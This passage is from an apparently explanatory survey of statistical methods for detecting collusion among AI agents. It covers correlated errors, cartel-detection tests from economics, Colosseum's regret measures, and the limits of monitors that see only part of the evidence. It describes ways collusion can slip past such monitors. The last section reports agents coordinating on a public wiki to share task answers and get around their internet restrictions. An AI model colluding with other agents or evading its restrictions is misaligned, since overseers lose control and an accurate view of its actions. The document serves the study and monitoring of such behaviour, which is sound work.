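The same formula could be used to limit a group's influence without accusing anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested CorrFilter, a rule that gives less weight to a majority whose members tend to make the same errors. Eight judges with a correlation of 0.5, for instance, would count as 1.8 judges. The rule needs some trusted answers to estimate the correlations, and it isn't always an improvement. A program that selected among several voting rules picked plain majority voting for each of eight other datasets.

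Forecasts seem to be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. But some of this correlation can come from measuring the errors against the same outcomes. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

A fair baseline is also hard to find for free text. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. On average, the 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight different models. A reply, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), looked at pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8,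 the original paper's threshold for convergence. A monitor with that threshold would flag many agents just because they answered the same question.

### Accounting for known causes

Economists who look for cartels face a similar difficulty, because honest firms' prices rise and fall together when their costs do. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) presents two tests for collusion in auctions where the lowest bidder wins a contract.

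- Conditional independence: predict each firm's bids from publicly known costs, such as its distance from the site. The residuals, meaning the differences between actual and predicted bids, should be uncorrelated if firms are competing.
- Exchangeability: only costs should affect bids, so two firms that swapped costs should also swap bids. Cartel members fail this test if they compete less fiercely with each other than with outsiders.

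They applied the tests to 138 contracts in the American Midwest for seal coating, a type of road maintenance. Of the 23 pairs of firms that had met in at least four auctions, four failed the first test at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one failure. The pair with the clearest result had met 67 times, and the correlation between their residuals was −0.52. Collusion can produce a negative correlation because one firm may bid high for show when it is the other's turn to win, so a search for excessive similarity would have missed this pair.

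The owner of one of the two firms had earlier received a prison sentence for bid rigging. Even so, Bajari and Ye concluded that competition was the more likely explanation, because collusion would have implied profit margins much higher than industry experts found plausible.

An omitted common cause can look like collusion. In an early version of Bajari and Ye's analysis, many pairs of firms failed. Contractors pointed out that it ignored how familiar each firm was with a state's regulations, so Bajari and Ye added a measure of this. They also acknowledge that a cartel can pass both tests if every member works out its competitive bid and multiplies it by 1.1.

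Imhof (2017), in *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, tried the tests on a known cartel. From 1999 to 2005, every road builder in the Swiss canton of Ticino took part in rigging every contract. Yet 89% of pairs of firms passed the test of conditional independence, and 68% passed the test of exchangeability. When Imhof kept only the auctions that one of the two firms had won, 69% of pairs failed the conditional independence test. Part of that improvement may be spurious, because selecting auctions by who won can also create a negative correlation between honest firms' bids.

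For agents, the known causes of similarity include the task, the prompt, the documents they have read and the model they run on. The model's effect is easier to remove when the agents are copies of one model, because the operator can measure that model's usual answer to each question and subtract it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) did this for rough numerical estimates. The correlation between two copies' errors fell from about 0.91 to between −0.01 and 0.03, so the mistakes that the copies shared accounted for nearly all of it.

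A monitor could look for collusion by comparing how agents behave together with how they behave alone. Suppose a model working alone approves a flawed piece of code 10% of the time. Two independent copies should both approve it 1% of the time, so if a working pair does so 8% of the time, something connects the two agents. The connection may be innocent, since one agent may have honestly persuaded the other. Rerunning agents is also difficult if the websites or files they acted on have since changed.

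The result also depends on controlling for the right causes. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each question was for weaker models, the average error correlation between leading models barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. The leading models' errors must therefore be correlated for some reason other than the difficulty that weaker models experience.

### Language models as bidders

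*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026; not the group that designed AcMAS) applied a test of this kind to language models. Twenty models from 19 developers, each given three different prompts, bid in simulated auctions without communicating. When the auditor controlled for all six observable features, the correlation between the residuals was 0.053 for two agents on the same model and 0.0001 for agents on different models. When the auditor controlled for only two of the features, the same-model correlation was 0.110, so about half of it came from the four features left out.

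Even agents that never communicate can cost the seller money this way. In these auctions, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If two bids are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3 when they are independent but only 1/2 when they are always identical. Xu and colleagues prove that a test of one agent at a time can't detect the connection. Each agent's own bids have the same distribution in both cases, so the test is equally likely to raise an alarm.

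Comparing pairs of agents can detect collusion, but only if ordinary pairs are nearly independent. Bidders were not nearly independent in one real market, the auctions in which firms bid to assemble blocks for the Ethereum blockchain. To keep false alarms at 5%, Xu and colleagues would have had to set the threshold for the residual correlation somewhere between 0.50 and 0.81, so a correlation of 0.053 would go unnoticed. A longer record didn't lower the threshold. This analysis assumes the existing bidders are honest, which nobody can be sure of.

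Another approach is to look for choices that no honest bidder would make. *Missing Bids* (2023) proposes "safe tests", which competitive bidders always pass. In some Japanese auctions for public works, hardly any losing bids were close to the winning ones. The winners could have asked for a little more with almost no risk of losing, and competing firms would have done so.

### Falling short of the best joint result

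*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also judges agents by their choices rather than their similarity. Its agents schedule meetings, divide up software jobs or transfer hospital patients, and a formula scores every possible combination of choices. The overall regret is the gap between the group's score and the best possible score. In practice, the score that the same agents reach under normal conditions can be used in place of the best possible score.

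Nakamura and colleagues measure who benefits by calculating how much more each agent could have scored by changing only its own choice. The "coalition advantage" is the outsiders' average minus the suspects' average. If outsiders could each have gained 4 points and suspects only 1, the advantage is 3. This might happen if the suspects had misled the outsiders about their options.

Detecting collusion requires both the overall regret and the coalition advantage. In the hospital task, some coalitions had instructions to benefit themselves without lowering the total. When they included the agent that controlled shared resources, the overall regret stayed near its normal level, and usually only the coalition advantage revealed them. Coalitions that sabotaged the task at their own expense usually showed up only in the overall regret.

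Both numbers can also miss a coalition. Suppose two agents agree to take all the easy jobs, and the others make the best of what remains. None of the others could have done better by changing only its own choice, so the coalition has no advantage on this measure. If the total is unaffected, overall regret is also zero.

A language model also rated the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Some agents planned to collude but made harmless choices, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper".

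In the main experiment, two agents with ordinary instructions got a private channel. The coalition advantage rose for 11 of 19 models, and the rating of the messages rose by at least one point for two models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude, but the 11 models are weak evidence. If the channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise for 11 or more models about a third of the time by chance. The evidence is much clearer for agents instructed to favour themselves, where both measures rose for 15 of the 19 models.

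Colosseum requires a score for every outcome, a way to divide that score among the agents, and a list of suspects. A company that asks agents to write software or negotiate a contract rarely has such a score or a way to divide it. Regret also can't distinguish collusion from incompetence. Two copies of a model with the same gap in their knowledge may both choose badly without colluding, and most of the teams in these experiments ran on a single model.

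### Agents on different models

The cosine similarity between two different models' activations is undefined if their layers differ in size, and meaningless even if the sizes match, because the neurons don't correspond. Measures such as CKA avoid this by comparing how each model's responses to different inputs relate to one another, but both models have to process the same inputs, and agents in different roles read different things. Kim and colleagues mention research on translating embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text, from one model to another. That might eventually make activations comparable too, but a monitor would still need access to both models' activations.

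Goel and colleagues prefer to compare outputs because outputs are available for any model, including those that companies offer only over the internet. However, a monitor that relies on outputs misses any signs of collusion that appear only in activations.

Mixing models doesn't reliably prevent collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a larger and a smaller model still kept prices high, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models from different providers colluded about as much as copies of one model did. Different models may also coordinate without exchanging messages, by choosing an option that stands out to all of them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) examines this in more than 20 models.

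Mixing models helps with detection if it makes honest agents less alike, but the choice of models matters. Among the judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a weaker open-weight one was only 0.07.

### Agents with different operators

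When the agents belong to different companies, each monitor may have only part of the evidence. A company can record its own agents' activations and rerun those agents, but it sees only the public behaviour of other companies' agents. A marketplace or website sees what all the agents do there, but not their prompts, models or private messages, so it can't account for many of the known causes of similar behaviour, as a test like Bajari and Ye's requires.

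Someone checking for similarity may not know how many parties they are dealing with. One company can lawfully bid under several names, and its bids will resemble each other just as conspirators' bids might. Xu and colleagues found that 40 bidding identities on the Ethereum market belonged to 23 operators. Grouping the identities by operator more than tripled a standard index of market concentration. They argue that regulators should count independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove conspiracy.

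A case from 2026 shows how a statistical test can go wrong when it relies only on public records. Over about six weeks, thousands of agents that described themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board. They posted about 18,000 times under more than 3,700 names, sharing answers to their tasks and a way around their internet restrictions.

*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tested whether different agents edited the same page close together in time more often than chance would predict. The first result was highly significant but meaningless, because the program had excluded pairs of edits by the same agent before counting, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs were by different agents. After correcting this, Murtuza found instead that edits close in time tended to come from the same agent. Yet the agents were openly coordinating. A search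 for words such as "relay", "cohort" and "confirmed" found messages between agents in 4,320 edits, nearly a third of the total.
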